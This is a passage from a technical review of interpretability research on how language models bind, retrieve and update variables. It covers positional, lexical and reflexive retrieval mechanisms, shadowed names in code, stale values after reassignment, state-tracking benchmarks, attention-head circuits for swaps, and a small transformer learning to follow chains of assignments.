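Some of the stories also state whether one character can see what the other does, which resembles scope. If Carla can see Bob, the right answer to what she believes is in his bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". The team copied activations from stories in which one character could see the other into stories in which she could not. Copying them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the team copied both. We would expect this if a pointer in the question has to match an address in the visibility sentence.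 A program has no such sentence, so a model would have to infer visibility from how the code is nested.

### Three mechanisms and four friends

Order alone had explained the answers well in texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups in *Mixing Mechanisms* and distinguished three mechanisms by what the model carries to the last token before it retrieves the answer:

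- The positional mechanism carries the place of the group in the list, such as "second".
- The lexical mechanism carries the name in the question. "Lexical" here refers to words and has nothing to do with lexical scope.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a direct pointer to the answer.

Their main example pairs four people with the things they love.

| Place | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
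| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

Researchers run the model on both texts and copy the last token's vector from the second run into the first. If the vector carries the position "second", the model answers "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the first text. If it carries the name "Ann", the model answers "ale", because Ann loves ale in that text. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie". If the copied vector makes no difference, the answer is still "tea".

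The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?" Tim comes before tea in the text, so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, and the model cannot find the name by searching for one paired with tea. It can instead copy a pointer to Tim onto the token "tea". When asked the question, the model finds "tea", reads the pointer and follows it back to Tim.

The model could also answer "pie" if the copied vector already held the word itself. To rule this out, the team changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text never mentions. The copied vector did not make the model answer "cod", which is what one would expect from a pointer with nothing to point to. Copying the vector from one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

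The team tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks. Position was reliable only near the ends of the list. In the middle of lists of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the correct one, so the model's information about position was approximate. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when it was the first.

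To see whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the model's choices, the team combined them in one formula. Let *p*, *l* and *r* be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of group *i* is then

Y(*i*) = w_pos · N(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + w_lex(*l*) · [*i* = *l*] + w_ref(*r*) · [*i* = *r*]

where N is a bell curve centred on *p* and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on *p* and is greater in the middle of the list. Position therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, while the other two mechanisms each raise only one.

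The team fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's answers on a task about musicians, using 70 percent of the 8,000 possible combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. On combinations held back for testing, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. The paper's figure of 95 percent agreement refers to this similarity, not to the share of answers predicted correctly. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Position still matters, because leaving it out of the full formula lowered the score to 0.67.

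The number of groups affected the results more than the length of the text did. When the team padded shorter lists with filler to the length of 20-group lists, the results changed little. With much more filler, about 500 tokens between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and position became a little more influential but also less exact, especially in the first half of the list. If the same happens in code, a model may be worse at matching a name to a definition far above it in a long file.

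A model that uses the grid Dai and colleagues found is also retrieving items by their order. But the researchers phrased their questions as analogies, because the model could have answered direct questions by matching their wording against the text. The experiments therefore show that a model can use the grid when matching words is difficult. They don't show how often it uses the grid otherwise.

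### Separating name and order inside an attention head

An attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show why a head preferred one token to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into parts. It studies heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B that attend to the correct box in lists of nine objects in nine boxes.

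Let *q* be the head's query vector at the last token and *k* its key vector at a box label. To isolate order, the method compares boxes whose place in the list matches that of the object in the question with boxes whose place does not:

ΔC = E[*q* *k*ᵀ | same place] − E[*q* *k*ᵀ | different place]

E is the average over many texts. Because the objects are shuffled between texts, most of the information unrelated to order cancels out. The strongest directions in ΔC show where the head encodes order in its queries and keys. A similar comparison, using copies of the texts with a different object in the box, isolates the name. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and the name nine or ten.

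The team then swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and another one. Swapping either the order part or the name part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. This supports the idea that models mix the two signals, and it shows that a single head can use both. Some of the score remained unexplained. The method can find only features that a researcher thinks to compare, and the team did not look for the reflexive pointer.

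### Training and design change the mixture

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) first observed that the version of Qwen3 8B that can also process images was better than Qwen3 8B itself at finding facts in long texts. It scored 76.0 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for Qwen3 8B, although the task contained no images.

To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on a small puzzle. A text might describe a red circle and a green triangle, assign an item to each shape, then ask which item goes with red. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, the model was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2 percent on longer ones. They continued training with images in place of the descriptions, then with a mixture of images and text. The model's accuracy on longer lists in plain text rose to 69.5 percent. Using the interventions from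 *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that the model had relied almost entirely on position before the additional training and relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, which they call symbolic, afterwards.

Their explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its position doesn't help the model find it. Images also take up many tokens, which exposes the model to longer inputs. As a control, the team inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5 percent without images and 83.6 percent with them, so longer inputs account for only part of the improvement.

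The text-only model had learned a shortcut. One part of it encoded the position of "red" in the list, another encoded the position of "circle", and the model selected the item for which the two positions matched. Probes found little information about the colour at the token for the shape. The model could answer every question of the usual length without storing the fact that the circle was red.

In the released Qwen models, the ratio of lexical to positional answers was higher in each version with image training:

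| Model | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Released versions may differ in more than their image training, so the small model is the better evidence for the cause.

The mechanism a model favours also depends on how it represents position. Most language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many newer models vary this between layers, for example by using it only in layers that attend to a short stretch of text. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models on the tasks from *Mixing Mechanisms*. Position was the most common mechanism in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding throughout, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in each of the other nine. Position's share of the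 classified answers ranged from 22 percent in Gemma 4 2B to 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B. These results disagree with those of Buzeta and colleagues on whether the text-only Qwen models favour position. The two teams may have used different tasks and layers, so the shifts they report are more informative than the exact shares.

A comparison of three otherwise similar models with 665 million parameters shows that the encoding itself has an effect. Restricting the encoding to the layers with a short view roughly halved the ratio of positional to other answers, from 0.30 to 0.14, while a short view alone did not have this effect. With the restriction, the accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list also fell from 94.8 to 82.7 percent, but a probe for the paired object stayed at about 99 percent.

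### When two definitions share a name

The items in each list in *Mixing Mechanisms* are distinct, including in the Python dictionary task, where each dictionary has its own variable name. When one variable shadows another, the two share a name, so retrieval by name has two matches. Reassigning a variable also repeats its name, but the later value replaces the earlier one.

The nearest evidence comes from another test by Enouen and Galhotra. They hid four facts in a long text, each under a four-word key, and asked the models for one of the facts. They then made the keys more alike. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the small models.

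| Words the keys share | Rotary encoding in every layer | Only in layers with a short view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| One | 90.8 | 73.0 |
| Two | 84.6 | 57.4 |
| Three | 70.8 | 52.6 |

The second model relies less on position, and it did worse at every level of similarity. But when a question asked for all the values stored under one key, it scored 80.8 percent, compared with the first model's 35.0. Relying on names seems to help a model find everything that matches but hurt it when it has to choose among close matches. Shadowing is even harder because the names are identical.

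The program in the previous section illustrates what the three mechanisms would do. It sets `rate` to 3 on line 1 and to 8 inside `f` on line 3, and the correct answer for `g()` is 3. The following account is a prediction from the experiments on lists, not a result. It treats `rate` and 3 as one pair and `rate` and 8 as another.

The lexical mechanism would carry the name `rate`. In the lists, this signal seems to need little more than the word in the question. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped that word from attending to any of the listed items, Gemma 2 2B still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly. In the program, the signal would then contain nothing about `g`, and both definitions would match it. If the match adds the same weight *w* to each, and other signals add *a* to the score of 3 and *b* to the score of 8, then

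P(3) / P(8) = exp((*w* + *a*) − (*w* + *b*)) = exp(*a* − *b*)

However strongly the model relies on the name, the name can't distinguish between the two values, so even a slight preference for nearby definitions could decide the answer.

The positional mechanism would encode the pair's place as "first" or "second", but the model must find the right pair before it can encode that place. The answer is 3 if it picks the pair on line 1 and 8 if it picks the one on line 3. The reflexive mechanism has the same problem, because the model must choose the value before it can form a pointer to it. The reflexive mechanism would probably also play only a small part here, since the value comes after the name in an assignment.

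| Mechanism | What it would carry | Predicted answer for `g()` |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the chosen definition | 3 if an earlier step chose line 1, otherwise 8 |
| Lexical | The name `rate` | 3 or 8, with no preference |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the chosen value | 3 if an earlier step chose line 1, otherwise 8 |

The same reasoning applies to the original program, in which the second `rate` is a parameter of `f`. There, however, the wrong answer is 10, and the model also has to connect the parameter to the call.

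A model could avoid the ambiguity by matching a more specific name, such as "`rate` at the top level" instead of just `rate`. Lee and colleagues' method could test for this by comparing a head's keys at definitions of `rate` that are visible where the name is used with its keys at definitions that are not. The test would then check whether swapping the difference between the two sets of keys moves the head's attention.

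One could also adapt the example with Ann and Tim. In both programs below, `f` and `h` return their own `rate`, and the last function, `g`, returns `rate` without defining it.

| Place | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rate = 3` at the top level | `rate = 9` in `f` |
| 2 | `rate = 8` in `f` | `rate = 4` at the top level |
| 3 | `rate = 5` in `h` | `rate = 7` in `h` |
| 4 | `fee = 4` at the top level | `fee = 6` at the top level |
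| Last line | `print(h())` | `print(g())` |
| Output | 5 | 4 |

As before, the test would copy the last token's vector from the second program into the first, at a layer before the model retrieves the number. An answer of 8 would mean that the vector carried a position in the list, and 4 would mean that it carried a pointer to the value. If it carried only the name `rate`, the answers should be spread over 3, 8 and 5. A consistent answer of 3 would mean that the model had looked for the `rate` visible inside `g`, whether it determined which one that was before the copied vector was formed or in later layers.

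## Keeping track of a variable after it is reassigned

In the retrieval experiments, each pair appeared once and never changed, but programs often reassign variables. The old assignment then stays in the text under the same name, and a model has to use the newer one. It should do so only if both assignments are to the same variable, which depends on scope.

### One assignment with two possible effects

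These two programs differ only in the words `global rate` on line 3:

```python
rate = 3
def f():
    global rate; rate = 8
f()
print(rate)
```

```python
rate = 3
def f():
    rate = 8
f()
print(rate)
```

In Python, `global rate` makes the name `rate` inside the function `f` refer to the top-level variable. Without it, assigning to `rate` there creates a new variable that exists only during the call.

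| Step | With `global`: top-level `rate` | Without: top-level `rate` | Without: `rate` inside `f` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 runs | 3 | 3 | Does not exist |
| Line 4 calls `f`, which runs line 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| The call ends | 8 | 3 | Does not exist |
| Line 5 prints | 8 | 3 | |

A model that always takes the latest value written next to the name answers 8 for both programs, while one that tends to fall back on old values answers 3 for both. Each gets one program right. The first model is right when the variable is truly reassigned, so a test that includes only true reassignments can't distinguish it from a model that follows scope.

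### Old values that come back

*When Context Changes* (2026) calls it a stale binding when a model returns a variable's outdated value. In its test, a text repeatedly reassigns a variable, with unrelated lines in between. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. The remaining two were other values that appeared in the text. In nearly all of these errors, then, the models had matched the name correctly but chosen the wrong assignment to it. The error still occurs in the strongest models when the updates are complex.

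Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured how the number of updates affects accuracy. They gave models texts that assigned between 3 and 400 values to each of 46 keys, in shuffled order, then asked for the last value of every key. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. It fell similarly when they kept the text length constant. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore earlier updates helped very little.

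The activations also keep the old value. In the dialogues that *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined, probes could read both the old and the new value after an update, but could hardly identify which was current.

### From boxes to programs

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the best-known test of state changes in 2023. It uses ordinary English to describe the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. GPT-3.5 could follow some of these changes, but GPT-3 seemed unable to. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code made the difference.

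In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were consistently better at tracking boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B, which mostly did no better than a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with each box. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit, but the mathematical datasets were generally much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that code helps more than the same amount of mathematics would.

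As the previous section described, fine-tuning Llama 7B on arithmetic clearly improved its accuracy on boxes that never change. On boxes that do change, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose only from 4.3 to 5.9 percent, and neither the original nor the fine-tuned model beat the guessing baseline.

Current models are far better, though how much better depends on the kind of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which separates four kinds of update and tests each with sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments, in formats that include code and spreadsheets. The models in the last column are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

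| Kind of assignment | Example | Results for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| The variable keeps its first value | `x = 4` | Strong |
| A new constant replaces the old value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Strong |
| The new value depends on the old one | `x = x + 5` | Near zero on the longest inputs |
| Two variables exchange values | `x, y = y, x` | Near zero on the longest inputs |

In the last two rows, accuracy collapsed somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. When a variable is set to a constant, finding the latest assignment is enough, but `x = x + 5` also requires the previous value, and an exchange requires the history of another variable. Two older 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 percent accuracy even on constants and did no better than chance on exchanges.

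Real functions seem to include both easy and hard cases. StateBench counted the steps in CRUXEval functions at which changing a variable's value could alter the output. Many functions had very few such steps. In many others, these steps made up a large share of the total, as is typical of the harder kinds of update.

### Collecting the changes when the question comes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no record in CodeLlama 13B of the contents of all seven boxes, updated after every operation. Probes trained on the last token before the answer could tell whether an object was in the box named in the question almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. If the model replayed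 the operations one by one, the box's earlier contents would appear in earlier layers, but they didn't. The model seems to gather the relevant operations all at once when it reaches the question.

The model handles putting an object into a box much like the static pairings in the previous section. When an object is removed, the model instead marks the object's own token as removed, which lowers the object's score whichever box the question is about. The standard test can't reveal this problem because each object is in only one box, so Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which such a mark should cause errors. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

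| Text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing object in 59 to 74 percent of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures.

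The two pills are the closest example in this work to two variables named `rate`. If a model marked an old value as outdated without recording which variable it belonged to, an assignment inside `f` could cause the model to wrongly mark the top-level `rate` as outdated. Nobody seems to have tested this on code.

### A circuit for one exchange

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced a single update through four models from the Gemma and Llama families. In a typical text, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Boxes R and S are then swapped, and the model has to name the item in Box R. In Python, the swap would be `r, s = s, r`.

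The model could rewrite both pairs as soon as it reads the swap. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and redirect the search when the question comes. In terms of the tags from Feng and Steinhardt's work, if the text swaps boxes *i* and *j*, a question about box *k* would look for the object with tag ρ(*k*):

- ρ(*i*) = *j*
- ρ(*j*) = *i*
- ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other box

Interchange interventions on Gemma 2 9B supported redirection. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the text, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. Copying activations from the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, mostly on the box named in the question. Copying them from the last token before the answer had a stronger effect, on questions about all three boxes.

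Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible, using much the same method that Prakash and colleagues had used for boxes whose contents never change. They sorted the heads into five groups, ordered from the earliest step to the last.

| Group | Proposed job | Heads in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Binding anchors | Record which box is which | 0 |
| Swap position transmitters | Carry information from the swap sentence | 1 |
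| Position updaters | Work out the redirected place | 9 |
| Dereferencers | Bring that place to the last token | 17 |
| Answer retrievers | Attend to the object there and raise its score | 11 |

Gemma 2 9B had no binding anchors left after the team removed heads that contributed little. The information may already have been in the residual stream. The team tested each circuit the same way, counting an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among the candidates.

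| Model | Heads in the circuit | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

To find out which heads select the place, the team copied attention patterns from a text whose answer came from the first pair into one whose answer came from the second. In Gemma 2 9B, copying the dereferencers' patterns raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the receiving text, by 6.79 logits (the units of a model's raw scores). Copying the answer retrievers' patterns raised it by 2.17.

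Oh and Demberg also tested whether the dereferencers find the place by matching tags. They shifted the heads' queries towards the other pair's tag, then did the same with the keys. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| What changed | Shift in attention (log ratio) | Shift in the answer (logits) | Most-attended pair switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
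| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Both | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

If attention depends on a match, shifting both the queries and the keys should restore it, and the last row mostly fits this prediction for Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 3 12B, however, shifting the queries moved attention by only 0.26 and changed the most-attended pair less often than a shift in a random direction did. In the two Llama models, the keys mattered much more than the queries, and shifting both did not cancel the effect. All four models may redirect the search, but the evidence that they do this by matching tags is strong only for Gemma 2 9B.

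The main experiments use three boxes and one swap, although adding two boxes and an irrelevant second swap gave similar patterns of information flow. Swapping is also a different problem from overwriting, because the model has to use the pair for another box. After `rate = 8`, the new value is right beside the name, but the model has to select between two pairs that share that name.

### How many updates fit into the layers

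Gathering everything at the end works well if one assignment determines the answer. A series of swaps is harder because each swap acts on the result of the previous ones. A transformer that handled one swap per layer would need as many layers as there are swaps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the model can't continue the computation from its shallow layers at a later token, because those layers can't access results computed in deeper layers at earlier tokens.

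There is a faster method. Two exchanges in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model can combine neighbouring pairs first, then combine the results. For rearrangements *a*₀ to *a*₃,

*a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃)

Each layer doubles the number of steps that one vector can summarise. Eight rearrangements take three layers, and 64 take six.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that small transformers learn this method. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then used probes and interchange interventions to compare the models with four possible algorithms.

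| Algorithm | How it works | Layers needed for *n* steps | Found in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one step per layer | About *n* | No |
| Parallel | Computes the result in a fixed number of layers | Constant | No |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring steps, then the results | About log₂ *n* | Yes |
| Parity-associative | First finds whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then combines steps | About log₂ *n* | Yes |

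Knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even rules out half the possible orders, but models that relied on this shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. With either method, accuracy was near perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then dropped steeply. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

These networks were trained only on this task, so the results may not apply to large models. Tang and colleagues found no such build-up across layers in CodeLlama, and suggest that learning it helps models less when the text names every object an operation affects.

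*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can track such states if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every input length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies the limit to programs in which the next token depends on a growing number of lines of updates. In practice, training seems to be the tighter constraint. By the count above, 20 layers would be enough for about a million rearrangements, but the 275-million-parameter transformers trained on StateBench didn't fully learn exchanges even with 8 to 256 assignments, the range in their training data.

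Overwriting with constants needs no such depth, but it has a difficulty of its own. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, argue that finding the last of many assignments to a variable is something transformers don't reliably learn to do at lengths beyond their training. They avoid the problem by recording each change together with the old value. Suppose `rate` starts at 3 and the record then reads 3 → 8, 8 → 3, 3 → 5. One counts how often the variable took on each value, including at the start, and subtracts how often it left that value:

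- 3: 2 − 2 = 0
- 8: 1 − 1 = 0
- 5: 1 − 0 = 1

If a record lists the old and new values at each reassignment, the current value is the one that has been set one more time than it has been replaced, so the order of the record doesn't matter. When Kraus and colleagues added comments such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0` to straight-line code, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters gave many more correct final values without writing out any reasoning. They compared the commented code only with uncommented code, so some of the gain may come from stating each new value twice. In code with scopes, the record would also have to distinguish variables that share a name, such as two called `rate`.

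### Why printed values help, and what real code hides

A linear recurrent network reads text from left to right and stores what it has read in a matrix of fixed size. It updates this matrix *H* at every token, so the number of updates it can follow isn't tied to its number of layers. In DeltaNet, the design that Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied, the update is

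*H*ᵢ = (*I* − β *k* *k*ᵀ) *H*ᵢ₋₁ + β *k* *v*ᵀ

where *I* leaves everything unchanged and the network computes the strength β and the vectors *k* and *v* from the current token. If β is 2 and *k* points along the difference between two storage slots, the part in brackets exchanges their contents exactly. With β limited to 1, it can only shrink what is stored along *k*.

The team turned rearrangements into transcripts of an interactive Python session, in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and occasional `print` commands show some of them. Only the printed output depends on the variables' values, so the model can predict a command such as `a, b = b, a` without knowing what `a` holds, but it needs that value to predict the number after `print(a)`. If the session printed every variable each time, the model could ignore everything before the last printout.

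A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands, quickly lost accuracy as the prints grew further apart. When each command could rearrange all five variables instead of swapping two, it didn't learn the task. Of three networks with 280 million parameters trained from scratch on the harder commands, only a DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned to follow the variables. It did so in all five training runs and kept working on longer sessions with fewer prints. The other two were a transformer and a DeltaNet with β limited to 1. In the successful network, a single head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2, and reducing the range of β worsened the predictions only when done in that head.

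These sessions have no functions, so every assignment to a name writes to the same variable. They also show the network every change. Siems and colleagues point out that real code often doesn't, as in this line:

```python
if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a
```

The text doesn't determine whether the exchange happens, so a model has to give each possibility a probability of one half until a later `print` shows whether it did. The same uncertainty arises when a model skips the details of a long loop or has to work out a program's input from its output.

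A linear network has particular trouble tracking reassigned variables when a `print` rules out some possibilities, because the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to add to 1 and a linear update can't do that. If a program repeatedly makes an uncertain swap between two variables and prints only one of them, the stored weight for the other falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and eventually rounds to zero. Printing every variable from time to time prevents this. The analysis covers only two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so another way might work.

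Models also make mistakes about intermediate values in ordinary code. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 several equivalent programs for each of 60 problems. Without reasoning step by step, GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for 84.6 percent of the problems, but correctly answered only 19.0 percent of the questions about values during execution. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score on those questions to 64.9 percent. The questions deliberately target nested loops and complicated conditions, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

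### When the latest value is the right one

Taking the latest value is a sound rule if every assignment to the name writes a constant to the same variable, and if each runs exactly once, in the order of the text. Most of the tests with repeated updates to constants meet these conditions. Small changes to the program with `global` break them:

| Change to the program | Output | Latest number assigned to `rate` in the text |
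|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| `global rate` removed | 3 | 8 |
| Call to `f` removed | 3 | 8 |
| `rate = 5` added just before the call | 8 | 5 |
| `rate = 8` changed to `rate = rate + 8` | 11 | 8 |

Removing `global rate` is the only change that affects which variable line 3 writes to. The other three affect whether line 3 runs, when it runs and what it computes.

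## How a transformer learns to follow chains of assignments

An assignment can copy another variable's value instead of stating a number. After `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value of `z` is 8. Dereferencing means following such a chain to the value at its end. Wu, Geiger and Millière, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to do this and recorded how its method changed during training. Their programs contain only straight-line assignments, so the experiment does not cover scope.

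### Sixteen assignments and a question

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 assign either a digit or an earlier variable to a one-letter name, and the last asks for the value of one variable. This is a shortened example:

```
d = 3
b = 8
q = b
e = d
m = q
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, which is three steps from `z`. The lines for `d` and `e`, which form a separate chain, are distractors. So is `m = q`, which branches off the right chain but isn't needed to answer the question.

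In early trials with simpler programs, models learned to succeed without following the chain, for example by giving the value at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long chains more likely to grow, so that most programs would contain several long chains. They also included equal numbers of questions that take one, two, three and four steps.

The model resembles GPT-2 and has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained only on 450,000 programs, for 15 epochs. Each character is one token.

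### Three phases of training

Accuracy on new programs rose in two jumps, with a long plateau between them.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the number on line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

In the second phase, the model got over 90 percent of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65 percent when it was on line 2. Line 1 always contains a number, because there is no earlier variable to copy. A chain that starts there also has the most lines in which to grow, and the method of generating programs favours long chains. The rule therefore worked better on questions with several steps than on one-step questions, whose answer could be on any line. Someone who tested the model at this stage might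 have concluded that it was better at following longer chains.

Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. Wu and colleagues also left a tenth of the letter-digit combinations out of the training data, and the model did about as well as before, so it had not simply memorised which letters go with which digits.

### How the 8 moves along the chain

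To trace the number through the model, the team made a copy of each program with a different digit at the start of the chain, for example `b = 5` instead of `b = 8`. They then took the vector at one token and one layer from the model's run on the altered program and copied it into the run on the original. If the answer changed to 5, that vector was carrying the number towards the output.

The vectors that mattered for the chain from 8 to `z` were at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain, at `z` in the question and at the final colon. A similar test on single heads showed which heads move the number. Head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6.

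| Step | Where the 8 arrives | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|
| First | `b` in `q = b` | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third | `q` in `z = q`, then `z` in the question | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Last | The colon, where the model answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps. This suggests that the model stores a value in a similar form at each point in the chain, so the same head can read it in either place.

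If a program contains `b = 8` and then `q = b`, the model has to copy the 8 to the `b` in the second line, but the token `8` doesn't contain the name `b`. The model can solve this by first adding the name on the left of each line to the vector at the token on the right. The vector at `8` then contains both the value 8 and the name `b`, so an attention head at the later `b` can locate it by name and copy the value. The vector at that `b` now contains the value 8 and the name `q`, so the next line in the chain can use it in the same way.

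Wu and colleagues tested whether names and numbers occupy separate parts of these vectors. They reduced the activations to 256 dimensions and trained one classifier to predict the number on the right of a line and another to predict the name on the left. The classifiers selected 10 dimensions for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping only the number dimensions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for swapping only the name dimensions.

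This is better evidence than the clusters of letters Zhao and Du found in Qwen2.5-Coder, because here the name comes from the other side of the equals sign, so attention must have moved it. The swaps also show that the model uses the information.

However, the model does not seem to keep a complete table of variables. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31 percent of the values assigned so far, and the whole table in at most 9 percent of cases. The end of the line may be the wrong place to probe, since the interventions showed that the values were at the right-hand tokens. But the result agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for boxes, where CodeLlama gathered the relevant facts only when the question appeared.

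How the number moves through longer chains is less clear. In four-step programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, even though the model answered correctly. Its accuracy stayed high on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. A 12-layer model that moved the number one step per layer, starting in layer 6, would run out of layers on the longest of these chains. The model may instead combine links, such as working out that `z` leads to `b` before the 8 arrives, but the interventions did not test this.

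Following a 13-step chain may also be easier than it sounds. In a program with 16 assignments, a chain that long leaves only three lines for distractors, so most variables hold the correct answer. A better test would lengthen the program along with the chain, to keep the number of wrong candidates the same.

### The early rule stays in use

The model kept the line-1 rule even after it learned to follow chains. In the finished model, when the answer to a question with two or more steps is on line 1, the first layer moves the number directly to the final colon, bypassing the lines between. Replacing the vector at the colon just after that layer changed the answer in over 80 percent of these programs, and continued to do so for the rest of training. The line-2 rule, by contrast, mattered only early in training.

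In the example above, the line-1 rule favours 3. The correct answer, 8, reaches the colon only in layer 11 and has to outweigh the 3. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the rule and overrides it only when needed.

On programs of other lengths, from 2 to 25 lines, the model's accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later. If the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Answers on line 1 should be the easiest, because the early rule and the chain lead to the same number. If the general mechanism worked on every program, it would have given the right answer when the rule failed. The model seems never to have learned to use this mechanism for chains that start on line 1, because the rule already handled almost all of them in training.

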